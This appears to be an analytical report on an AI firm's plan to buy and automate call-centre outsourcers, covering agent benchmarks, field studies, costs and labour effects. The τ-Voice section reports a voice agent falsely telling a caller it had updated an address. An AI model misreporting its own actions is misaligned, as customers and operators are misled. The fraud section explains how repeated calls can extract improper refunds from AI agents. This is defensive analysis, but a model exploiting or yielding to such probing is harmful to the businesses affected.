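PolyAI, one of Yellow.ai's competitors, considered the same plan in 2019 and rejected it. Its chief executive, Nikola Mrkšić, describes the decision in an article he wrote with Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist. PolyAI spent six months studying the idea, visited more than ten call centres, got to know three large outsourcers and hired advisers from the industry. It concluded in its board papers that outsourcers are "not trusted to innovate, not rewarded for innovating, and not allowed to innovate".

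PolyAI's reasons, discussed in the previous section, were that clients control the systems, billing is hourly and contracts are short. AI has improved a lot since 2019, but these problems come from the contracts, so better models don't remove them. Mrkšić does have an interest in making this argument, because PolyAI sells software to outsourcers, and a rival that owned call centres could take business from both PolyAI and the outsourcers.

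Benaich and Mrkšić also doubt that investors will ever value an automated outsourcer like a software company. In June 2025 they found that Concentrix, Genpact and Infosys, which had all invested heavily in automation, traded at 5 to 23 times EBITDA, against 22 to 92 times for software companies such as Salesforce. They put Concentrix's EBITDA margin at about 10%, well below the 16% it reports after adjustments, but its multiple was low whichever figure is used. They accept that AI roll-ups may still make money, though less than venture capitalists hope. This is fair, and the plan in the previous section could make that more modest return.

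Backers have a good reason for buying firms rather than just selling them software. Will Quist of Slow Ventures, an American investment firm, says the gain from selling software in many old industries is "not worth the squeeze", as quoted by Contrary Research. Sales take a long time, a few large suppliers control prices, and customers put off paying. Slow Ventures would rather buy one firm, equip it with its own software and use the extra profit to buy the next. Yellow.ai's founders may well feel the same, because after ten years of selling software the company has $34 million of revenue.

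ChenLi Wang of WndrCo, another investment firm, makes a second argument, quoted in Enterprise AI Trends. If a software start-up fails, there is usually nothing left, but if an AI roll-up fails, "you still have an accounting firm". This argument works well for accounting firms, whose clients need a tax return every year and don't like explaining their affairs to someone new, but less well for call centres. If Yellow.ai's software failed to automate a call centre, the clients could move to an outsourcer with better software, and Yellow.ai would still have to pay the staff and rent.

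General Catalyst argues that AI lets a firm do more for its clients as well as do the same work with fewer people. An accountant who spends less time on forms can advise small businesses that could never afford advice before. This is partly true of call centres too, as the telecom company with the busy signals shows. But most retailers want fewer calls about faulty products, and an outsourcer can't create much new demand for such calls.

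### Yellow.ai compared with the others

Yellow.ai has more experience with customer-service software than Crescendo had when it bought PartnerHero, and it already has clients. It has far less money than Thrive Holdings or Long Lake, so it can't spread its risk over dozens of firms. It would also be unusual among these ventures in being listed. Crescendo and Thrive Holdings can choose which figures to publish, and Long Lake took Amex GBT off the stock exchange. Yellow.ai would have to publish quarterly results and audited annual accounts, so its shareholders should learn fairly soon whether margins are rising.

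| Company | Funding or price | Size at purchase | Who owns the AI software | Evidence of higher margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | $50M raised by October 2024 | PartnerHero: 3,000 staff, over 200 clients | Crescendo, using language models | Backer reports gross margins of 60–65% or more |
| Dwelly | Not public | Six letting agencies | Dwelly | Backer reports doubled EBITDA margins at some agencies |
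| Long Lake | $670M raised, then the $6.3B Amex GBT deal | 18 businesses, then Amex GBT with $2.7B of revenue | Long Lake | Backer reports productivity gains of 25–30% in one trade |
| Thrive Holdings | Over $3B raised | More than 70 businesses | Thrive's businesses, with OpenAI's help | Time savings only, reported by Thrive |
| Capgemini | $3.3B for WNS | About 65,000 staff | Capgemini and its suppliers | Forecast savings of €50–70M a year |
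| Teleperformance and Concentrix | Paid from their own business | About $10B of revenue each | The outsourcers and their suppliers | Margins flat or lower in 2025 |
| Yellow.ai | $30M to just over $200M before fees, probably under $50M | No purchase announced in August 2026 | Yellow.ai, using its own and other companies' models | None yet |

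## How much call-centre work can AI agents do?

AI agents can now handle most simple questions and many routine account changes. In text-based tests, they fix common technical faults almost every time. The evidence on disputes and distressed callers is much less encouraging. Easy calls tend to be short, so a call centre that automates half its calls will probably save less than half its labour.

### Five types of call

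In a simple look-up call, such as "where is my order?", the agent has to identify the caller, find one record and read it out. Mistakes usually do little harm, because the caller can ring again.

Changes to an account are harder. To exchange the kettle and send the new one to a different address, the agent must verify the caller's identity, check that the retailer's policy allows the exchange, and update two records correctly, since a mistake in the address could send the kettle to the wrong person.

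In technical diagnosis, the agent relies on the caller to inspect the device and carry out the tests. It can't see whether a kettle's light is on, so it has to ask, make sense of the answer and choose the next test. Callers skip steps, press the wrong button or say they have restarted something when they haven't.

A dispute begins when a customer contradicts the records. For example, the courier's system shows a delivery on Tuesday, but the customer says nothing came. Somebody has to decide whether to believe the customer and how much money to risk on that decision. An agent that sticks rigidly to policy will lose good customers, but giving in easily will attract people who make false claims.

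Distressed callers may need any of the above. A widow closing her husband's account is asking for an ordinary account change, but the agent has to make it correctly and without sounding cheerful. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports that voice models that excel at reading out booking references and bank details may struggle to express emotion.

### Why containment overstates success

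Suppose 100 people ring the retailer and an AI agent answers all of them. It passes 30 to staff. The other 70 never reach a person, so the containment rate is 70%. But 10 of those 70 hang up in frustration, and another 15 get a wrong or incomplete answer. The agent solves the problems of the remaining 45, so the resolution rate is 45%.

If the 15 ring again and the agent again keeps them from reaching staff, the retailer will have had 115 calls, of which 85 never reached a person. Containment will have risen to 74% because the agent gave bad answers. This matters because it is unclear which rate Yellow.ai's customer figures measure.

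Human agents also fail to solve many customers' problems. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. After 43% of chats, the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, and human workers had handled more than 98% of those chats. An AI agent with a 45% resolution rate may therefore be closer to human performance than it sounds. A buyer of call centres needs both the human and AI resolution rates for the same kinds of call.

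### How tau-bench tests an agent

The most widely used test of service agents is τ-bench (tau-bench), which Sierra, a rival of Yellow.ai, published in 2024. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions the agent can't see, such as to return a lamp but keep the bulbs. The agent gets the company's policy and a set of tools for reading and changing its database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct result, so an agent that sends a refund to the wrong card fails even if it was polite.

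The retail version has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change records, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents. There is also an airline version.

The test measures reliability by repeating each task. Its score, pass^k, is the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task. Its pass^1 is 75%. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight attempts, and both succeeded in 15 of them, so its pass^2 is 54%. The final score is the average over all tasks.

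*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) reported that in its first tests, even leading models such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. In retail, they succeeded on all eight attempts at a task less than 25% of the time.

A second version, τ²-bench, added technical support for mobile phones. The customer also has tools, for example to change a setting on the phone, and the agent has to explain what to do. Agents initially scored 18 to 25 points lower when they had to guide the customer than when they could do everything themselves, according to *DuplexWorld* (2026). The latest additions cover voice calls and a fictional bank, where the agent must find the relevant policy among Sierra's 698 documents while the customer waits.

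### The scores in 2026

Text agents now score close to the maximum on the older tests. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 99.3% on the phone-support tasks (LLM Stats, *Tau2 Telecom*) and 91.9% on the retail tasks (LLM Stats, *Tau2 Retail*). Stronger models have come out since.

Voice agents started with much lower scores. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 of these tasks. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. The voice models completed 31% to 51% on a clear line with American speakers, and 26% to 38% when the researchers added background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

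Many of the failures came at the start of the call, when the agents misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out letter by letter, and then couldn't find the account. Others came at the end, as when one agent told the caller that it had updated a shipping address but had changed nothing.

Voice models have improved very quickly since then. The best τ-Voice score measured by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, rose from 52.1% in June 2026 to 79.9% by mid-November. The test doesn't seem to have become easier, because models listed both times kept the same scores. The next table uses figures from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* and adds an older model for comparison.

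| Voice model | τ-Voice tasks completed | Success with live callers | Seconds before it speaks | Cost per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% | 92.3% | 0.61 | $4.20 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 74.5% | 87.4% | 1.34 | $5.83 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% | 0.81 | $4.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 68.6% | 89.1% | 1.35 | $3.50 |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 30.4% | 89.4% | 0.98 | $11.08 |

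The column for live callers comes from a separate test in which real people phone the agent with simpler requests. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* gives examples such as booking a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30 or ordering two pizzas and a side for under $45. OpenAI's model from August 2025 succeeded on 89% of these calls but only 30% of the τ-Voice tasks. Simple phone bookings were therefore already feasible in 2025, and the past year's progress has mostly been on harder calls.

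The simulated callers are still easier to deal with than real ones because, as Ray and colleagues point out, they are more patient and never forget anything. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people when testing agents. Grading depends on the database and on whether the customer got the right information, so an agent can pass τ-Voice even if it infuriates the caller.

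### Would it work eight times in a row?

An agent that completes 91.9% of retail tasks on one attempt will complete between 51% and 91.9% of them on all eight attempts if it tries each task eight times. The share is 51% if every task has the same 8.1% risk of failure, and 91.9% if the agent always completes the same tasks and always fails the rest. For the best voice agent, the range is 17% to 80%.

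A call-centre owner would much rather have the second kind of agent. If an agent always fails at exchanges involving two orders, the owner can send those calls straight to staff. If it fails at random, someone has to check every call.

### AI that helps staff

The best-known field study tested AI as an assistant to workers rather than a replacement for them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, mostly in 2020 and 2021. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and workers decided whether to use them. Workers with the assistant solved 15% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained the most, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little.

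Alibaba found a similar pattern in a later experiment, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). The weakest fifth of its workers responded about 12% faster with AI help. The strongest fifth responded about 9% more slowly, and their customers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes. The AI's suggestions may have distracted these stronger workers.

A 15% rise in output means the same work takes 13% fewer hours. At the imaginary outsourcer with a $70 million labour bill, that would save about $9 million a year before software costs. This is far less than the $28 million saved by removing 40% of the labour, but the clients wouldn't have to let software talk to their customers unsupervised.

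### AI that takes over the conversation

Wang and colleagues report one of the few randomised experiments on replacing human work with AI. In August 2024 Alibaba assigned 302 of its workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard requests, while another 345 worked without it. The experiment covered 680,676 chats.

Only 5.8% of the chats were standard enough for the AI agent to attempt. Of the 11,069 that it handled, it finished 35% without a person. Multiplying the two gives about 2% of all chats. That sounds dismal, but an older chatbot had already dealt with many of the easiest questions, and the agent used a language model from more than two years ago. Today's agents could surely attempt a much larger share. The experiment is more useful for what happened when the agent needed help:

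| How the chat went | Share of AI-handled chats | Time compared with staff alone | Change in rating (out of 5) | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35.0% | −65% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| AI reached a technical limit | 44.1% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | Down 3 points, weak evidence |
| System detected an upset customer | 8.6% | +41% | −0.93 | Up 6 points |

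Customers were no more likely to return after a chat the AI agent completed alone than after a chat with a person, so the agent probably solved the problem about as often as a person did. Customers still rated it much lower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its communication style.

Handovers of upset customers are more worrying. The monitoring system called in a worker only after the conversation had gone badly for some time, and the workers then sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than they did after technical handovers. They may have thought it was too late to satisfy the customer. A call-centre owner would do better to send such customers to a person at the first sign of frustration, or before the AI agent answers.

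On the chats that the AI agent couldn't attempt, the workers were also 1.8% faster and ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because they had to switch between customers less often. Across all chats, the average time fell by 3.2%, with no clear change in quality.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, only partly changed its mind after replacing service staff with AI, though it is the best-known example of such a reversal.

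In February 2024 Klarna announced that its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. By December 2024 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was arguing that AI could eventually replace all jobs, according to Fortune (2024).

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna would hire people again so that customers could always speak to a person. He admitted that the company had focused too much on cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Gizmodo). Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna at first had only two new freelance agents, in a pilot that let people work from anywhere in Sweden at hours they chose.

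Klarna kept the assistant, and a spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive that it still handled two-thirds of enquiries and that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since its launch. Siemiatkowski still expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to 2,500 that year, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. By early 2026 Klarna said the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes the company's plan to have people serve its most valuable customers while AI answers the easy questions. So Klarna has backed away from the idea that it needs hardly any people, but it is automating more than before.

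An outsourcer's owner has reason to check the figure of 700, because 2.3 million chats a month spread over 700 people is about 155 per person per working day. Few people could handle that many unless most of the chats were very short.

In May 2025, Klarna also still used what Siemiatkowski called "the few thousand human agents" of its outsourcers, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. If that means 2,000 to 3,000 people, the assistant was doing roughly a fifth to a quarter of the combined work while handling two-thirds of the enquiries. This estimate is rough because some of those people may have done other jobs, but it suggests that an assistant's share of chats can be much larger than its share of the labour.

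### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, made a more basic mistake. In June 2025 it introduced a voice bot that asked callers what they wanted and passed them to the right specialist (iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). In July it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week (People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*).

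But the Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that call volumes were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed its decision to cut the 45 jobs, apologised and let the affected workers keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave. It confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to judge the jobs unnecessary.

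Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week didn't justify cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, that is 333 hours of work a week, enough for about nine full-time staff. At 20 minutes a call, it would be enough for about 18. The bank may have had other reasons for the size of the cut, but a bot that mainly directs calls to the right person leaves most of the work to that person.

The bank has carried on with AI, and in July 2026 it was preparing to extend its routing system beyond the retail bank (iTnews, *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*). It has also divided every job into its component tasks to see what AI might change, and is spending roughly A$90 million over three years on its workforce programme (Neely, *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task*, 2026). It should have done this before announcing the 45 cuts. The argument over jobs continued in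 November, when the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced two days of questions in parliament about AI and moving work abroad (The Queenslander, *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts*, 2026).

### What other companies have done

Most companies have been more cautious than Klarna. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025, and only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. Another 55% had kept staffing stable while handling more customers.

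Cuts, or at least plans for them, became more common in 2026. In a survey published in April, 31% of leaders had made or were planning AI-related layoffs of front-line staff by early 2027, and 63% were shrinking their teams gradually by not replacing staff who left, according to Gartner (2026). The 31% includes planned layoffs, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 20%.

Good data on rehiring is harder to find. Gartner predicted in February 2026 that half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles by 2027. The cases of Klarna and Commonwealth Bank are too few to confirm this forecast.

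### Delay, accents and languages

A conversation feels natural if the reply comes within about half a second, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article on voice models. Phonic's model comes close, at 0.61 seconds, and has the highest τ-Voice score, so a quick agent no longer has to be a less capable one. But that time doesn't include waiting for a client's order system. Look-ups are instantaneous in τ-Voice, while an outsourcer's clients may have systems that take five seconds to open a record.

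Accents can matter much more than the average score suggests. In Ray and colleagues' retail tests, varied accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 percentage points and that of Google's by only one. The voices were synthetic and all three models tested are old, so these numbers won't apply to today's products. Still, an owner would be wise to test an agent on recordings of the client's real callers, because a model can do well overall but fail one group of customers.

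There is less evidence on languages other than English. τ-Voice covers only English. AI Productivity reports that, in another comparison, OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5 answered about 20% of non-English prompts in English. OpenAI's translation model, released in May 2026, understands more than 70 languages but speaks 13 (OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026)). Yellow.ai advertises more than 135 languages, and quality surely varies a lot among them. English results may not carry over for an outsourcer serving callers in Tamil or Tagalog.

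### Wrong answers and fraud

A company can't usually escape responsibility by blaming its chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

When an outsourcer runs the agent, the retailer will normally have to compensate the customer and then try to recover the money from the outsourcer under their contract. An ordinary outsourcer might pass the claim on to its software supplier. If Yellow.ai owned the outsourcer, it would also be the supplier, so the loss would stay within the group.

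Software can prevent some of these mistakes. For example, it can check that the address in the database has changed before the agent tells the caller it has. An answer that sounds right but misstates the policy is harder to catch.

Fraudsters can exploit an AI agent's small inconsistencies by calling repeatedly. If an agent refuses an improper refund 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A human team might become suspicious after the third call. Fraudsters can also clone voices, so sounding like the account holder is now weak evidence of identity. The usual defences are limits on refunds, codes sent to the customer's phone, and blocks on repeated attempts, but these slow the service for honest callers and send more of them to staff.

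### What an automated call costs

At the prices in the table above, a six-minute call costs between 35 and 58 cents with the four best voice models, if the hourly rate applies to the whole call. The phone line and other software cost extra, which probably brings the total to a little above the 50 cents assumed earlier for the retailer's calls. At the imaginary outsourcer, the labour for the same call costs $1.75.

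The outsourcer saves less than the difference between these two numbers because it also pays for the AI agent's failed attempts. If the agent tries every call and resolves 60%, the average cost per call is 50 cents plus 40% of $1.75, or $1.20, a saving of 31%. If it resolves fewer than about 29% of calls, the outsourcer would be better off without it.

Where wages are low, an AI agent must resolve a larger share of calls to break even. If the labour for a call costs $1, that share is half. Outsourcers in India or the Philippines may therefore gain much less from automation than American ones, even though they are likely to be cheaper to buy.

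Mistakes can easily cost more than the software. If the AI agent made one more $30 error per 50 calls than a person would, that would add 60 cents to the cost of the average call, which is more than the 55-cent saving.

### What an owner could automate now

Simple look-ups are ready for automation by phone and chat. So are standard bookings, given how well voice agents do with live callers.

AI agents are ready to handle routine account changes in chat, where they complete more than 90% of the tasks in the retail test. By phone, the best agent fails about a fifth of the harder tasks, so the owner should start with changes that are easy to reverse and have the agent read the details back to the caller. The same applies to small refunds within a fixed limit.

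AI agents look promising for diagnosing known technical faults that have a standard sequence of steps. However, the near-perfect scores come from text conversations with simulated customers who describe their phones accurately. An owner could start with chat and have the AI agent hand over to a person after a few failed steps.

In disputes, AI agents can collect the facts and prepare the file, but a person should make any decision involving a substantial sum. Distressed callers should reach a person quickly. The Alibaba experiment is fairly clear evidence that a late handover makes things worse.

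An imaginary call centre with a mixture of all five types shows what this means for labour. The resolution rates are guesses that allow for real callers being harder than simulated ones:

| Type of call | Calls | Minutes each | AI agent resolves | Staff minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple look-ups | 35 | 4 | 80% | 112 |
| Account changes | 30 | 6 | 60% | 108 |
| Technical diagnosis | 15 | 12 | 40% | 72 |
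| Disputes | 12 | 12 | 0% | 0 |
| Distressed callers | 8 | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 7.6 on average | 52% | 292 of 764 |

The AI agent resolves 52% of the calls but saves only 38% of the staff's time. If staff need an extra minute on each remaining call, for instance to find out what the agent has already tried, the saving falls to 32%. The 40% cut in labour assumed for the imaginary outsourcer is optimistic for a call centre like this one. An outsourcer that mostly answers delivery questions could exceed it, but one that handles insurance claims or bank fraud would probably fall far short.

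## What would the plan mean for call-centre workers and callers?

Yellow.ai's plan would probably remove hundreds of call-centre jobs, because the company is unlikely to have the money to buy many outsourcers. If $35 million were left after redemptions and fees, it could buy businesses with about 1,300 employees. Automating 32% to 40% of their work would remove 400 to 500 jobs. With the full $200 million, the plan would remove about 2,300 to 2,900 jobs. Job losses would be much larger if the plan made money and bigger owners copied it.

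On its investor page, *Yellow.ai, Global Leader in Enterprise Agentic AI, to Go Public*, Yellow.ai advertises halving a client's "human agent headcount", but it doesn't mention the staff of the companies it would buy. It gives no target for job cuts there and doesn't promise redundancy pay or retraining. The registration statement should list severance costs or union disputes as risks if Yellow.ai expects them to be significant.

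### How to cut jobs without layoffs

Staff turnover, one of the problems a buyer inherits with a call centre, is also the easiest way to shrink one.

Call centres commonly lose 30% to 40% of their agents each year. If an owner stopped hiring at a centre with 1,000 agents and 35% left each year, 650 would remain after one year and about 423 after two.

This assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. In most call centres new recruits leave much faster than experienced staff, and after a year without hiring there are no new recruits. Say 400 of the 1,000 are in their first year and 60% of them leave, while about 18% of the others do. The call centre still loses 350 people in the first year, but far fewer after that:

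| Agents left | Everyone leaves at 35% a year | New recruits leave faster |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one year | 650 | 650 |
| After two years | 423 | 531 |
| After three years | 275 | 433 |

An owner who wants to cut 30% or 40% of the jobs can therefore rely mostly on turnover, but one who wants to cut 60% may have to lay people off or wait a long time. (Staff who expect the software to replace them may also leave sooner, starting with those who can most easily find another job.)

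If the software worked from the first day, layoffs would be cheaper than waiting for staff to leave. At the imaginary outsourcer with a $70 million labour bill, steady turnover of 35% a year would take about 14 months to reduce the workforce by 40%. In that time the owner would pay about $15 million in wages that immediate layoffs would have saved, while severance for those layoffs would be $7 million. But the owner has to connect and test the AI agents for one client after another, and needs most of the staff in the meantime. Turnover then reduces the workforce about as fast as the software can take over the work, and the owner pays no severance.

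Not replacing workers who leave is clearly better for current employees than layoffs, but it means fewer jobs for future applicants. A call centre with 1,000 agents and 35% turnover normally hires 350 people a year. If it stops hiring, nobody counts those 350 people as redundant.

There are signs of this in the wider American labour market. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed jobs, which include customer service, fell by 16% relative to the others, while employment of experienced workers held steady. An August 2026 update attributed the gap largely to weaker hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) also suggests that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. None of this proves that AI is the cause, but it is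 what we would expect if many employers were doing what Yellow.ai could do.

### Harder calls for those who stay

VIPdesk, the outsourcer that uses Yellow.ai's software, says its agents now "get to focus on the conversations that matter most". Those conversations also tend to be the most unpleasant, though many workers would welcome fewer questions about opening hours.

In the imaginary call centre with five types of call, disputes and distressed callers take up 35% of staff time before automation and 56% after AI agents have taken over much of the easier work. A worker who used to recover from an angry caller by answering three delivery questions would go straight to the next angry caller. Unless the owner raises pay or allows longer breaks, I expect turnover to rise, this time among the experienced workers the owner wants to keep.

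Guanzon (2026), in *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*, reports that AI already helps workers in Davao City, in the Philippines, reply faster, correct their grammar and cope with heavy workloads. But they do demanding shifts for low wages, and fear that the same software will eventually replace them.

### Where call-centre jobs are disappearing

Call-centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 study by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The study compares headcount at the end of each quarter with headcount a year earlier. Of the 70 comparisons since 2009, only the last eight show a fall, and the latest fall is the steepest.

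Revelio generally builds its estimates from people's online career profiles and adjusts them for workers without one. This method is good for following people from job to job but less reliable for estimating the total number of jobs, particularly in countries where few call-centre workers keep a profile.

The decline in call-centre employment started in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The best evidence that AI contributed comes from middle-income countries. Before ChatGPT appeared, call-centre employment there rose in step with other office work. Since then it has stalled or fallen, while other office work has kept growing. A general economic slowdown wouldn't explain that difference. The end of the pandemic boom in online shopping might explain part of it, because it reduced calls to retailers much more than it reduced accounting work.

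The fall has been slow so far, at 5.3% in about two and a half years, or roughly 2% a year. A call centre that stopped hiring could lose 35% of its staff in the first year. Teleperformance, now called TP, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, which is only about 2% of its revenue. But the chief executive of TaskUs, a smaller American outsourcer, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

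Forrester has forecast that half of call-centre workers could lose their jobs to AI by 2030, according to Lenta.ru's *Половине сотрудников кол-центров предрекли потерю работы из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg article. Employment would have to fall by about 15% a year to get there, much faster than the recent 2%. But AI voice agents have improved so much in the past year that the recent rate may be a poor guide.

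### What happens to people who leave

Most call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs don't move up to better ones. Revelio finds that only 10.8% go into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get more out of a product), or software and data, and median pay in those moves rises by 7% to 13%. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

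These figures should make us cautious about promises of retraining. In a Gartner survey cited by eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What's left for human agents?*, 85% of customer-service leaders said they were giving human agents wider duties as AI reduced the number of contacts. But giving wider duties to the agents who stay doesn't create jobs for the others. For example, if an outsourcer trains 400 people to supervise AI agents, clients might pay for only 40 of them.

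Mylene Cabalona leads the BPO Industry Employees' Network, a Philippine labour association. She told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the customer care multinationals came to the country for is "the first to be displaced by AI", according to Business Day's *AI poses a threat to Filipino call centre workers* (2024). She wants retraining alongside solutions to the industry's older labour problems.

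The loss of these jobs also matters to people who have never worked in a call centre, because call centres have long been a way into formal office work for young people and women in poorer countries. An International Labour Organization working paper, cited by Revelio, finds that the jobs most exposed to automation in such countries are a small share of employment but include many of these entry-level posts.

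### Why the Philippines is still hiring

In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports that Philippine call centres and related outsourcing added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7% increase to 1.68 million. The wider industry, which includes IT services, employed 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion.

This is far from what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in July 2025, when he described customer support as a category of jobs that was "totally, totally gone". He had changed his tone by the following summer, according to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the Philippine industry's customer-service association is happy with AI, though the association wants to reassure clients and recruits.

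Revelio and the Philippine industry can both be right. For example, if rich countries lost 100,000 call-centre jobs and the Philippines gained 60,000, the world total would fall even though Philippine employment grew. Some of the Philippine jobs may be work moved from rich countries to save money. The counts also differ because the Philippine one includes back-office work such as processing claims and ends in 2025, while Revelio's seems to run to June 2026.

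AI may help to move work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that countries can trade labour more easily when software helps with language. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports her argument alongside older research which found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. Software that softens accents could similarly make it easier to move phone work abroad.

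How long this can last depends on whether cheaper service leads to more of it. The forum post *Where will call center workers go* argues that there "really is a lump of calls to answer", so AI agents will take calls away from human workers. I think this is closer to the truth for calls about faulty kettles, since kettles don't break more often when the phone is answered faster. It's less true of medical administration or financial analysis, the kind of specialised work that Punongbayan hopes the Philippines will sell.

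The industry had aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes revenue that keeps rising while employment growth slows. Punongbayan warns that even continued job growth wouldn't show that AI is harmless, because hiring might have been stronger without it.

India has no equally clear count of call-centre jobs. Its main industry association, Nasscom, usually reports employment for the whole technology sector, so growth in software jobs could hide a fall in call-centre jobs. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has begun to replace tasks in both countries, but this is too vague to show whether Indian call centres are growing or shrinking.

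The Philippine outsourcing industry earns about $21,000 in revenue per worker, compared with IBISWorld's benchmark of $32,400. If Yellow.ai bought an outsourcer there, it would take on about 50% more workers for the same revenue. Automating each job would also save less money.

### Notice, severance and the sale of a company

The main US federal law on layoffs, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, applies to companies with at least 100 full-time employees. They must give 60 days' notice before they close a site with 50 or more workers, or lay off at least 50 people who make up at least a third of a site's workforce. The one-third threshold doesn't apply to layoffs of 500 or more people.

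At a site with 300 workers, federal law would require 60 days' notice for a 38% cut (114 layoffs) but none for a 32% cut (96 layoffs), which is just under a third of the workforce. It doesn't require severance pay in either case. Workers who leave by choice don't count toward the threshold, so an owner who relies on turnover could halve the workforce without notifying anyone. Some states have stricter rules. New Jersey, for example, makes large employers pay laid-off workers a week's wages for each year of service.

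Under Philippine law, an employer that dismisses people because it has installed labour-saving equipment must give them and the labour department a month's notice. It must also pay each worker a month's wages or a month's wages for every year of service, whichever is more. An agent with five years' service would get five months' pay, more than the three months assumed for the imaginary outsourcer. India generally requires a month's notice and 15 days' pay for each year of service.

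The sale itself should change little at first. If Yellow.ai buys a company's shares, that company still employs the staff on the same contracts. In Britain and the European Union, staff normally keep their terms and length of service even if the buyer takes over the business without buying the company. The buyer can still make redundancies later for genuine economic or technical reasons, and automating calls would often qualify. Employers planning large cuts there must first consult workers' representatives. In Britain, consultation must start at least 45 days before the first dismissal if 100 or more jobs are at risk. This gives a union time to check whether the software has really reduced the work, as the union at Commonwealth Bank did.

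### American proposals on offshore calls and AI

The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* would penalise companies that move call-centre work abroad. An employer with at least 50 call-centre workers would have to warn the Labor Department 120 days before moving 30% or more of a call centre's volume. The government would put the company on a public list for up to five years and deny it federal grants and guaranteed loans.

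Under the bill, replacing workers with software wouldn't count as moving the work. If Yellow.ai bought a call centre in Ohio and automated 40% of its calls, it would stay off the list, but it would probably be added if it then sent the difficult calls to Manila. The bill's only provision on job losses from AI is for a report about call centres that serve the federal government.

The bill would affect AI agents more through its rules for callers. A company would have to say at the start of a conversation that it was using AI, and transfer callers to a person in the United States if they asked. If a fifth of the callers whom an AI agent could have helped asked for a person instead, the saving in staff time in the imaginary call centre would fall from 38% to 31%. An outsourcer with all its staff in India would also have to hire a team in the United States or pay someone else to provide one.

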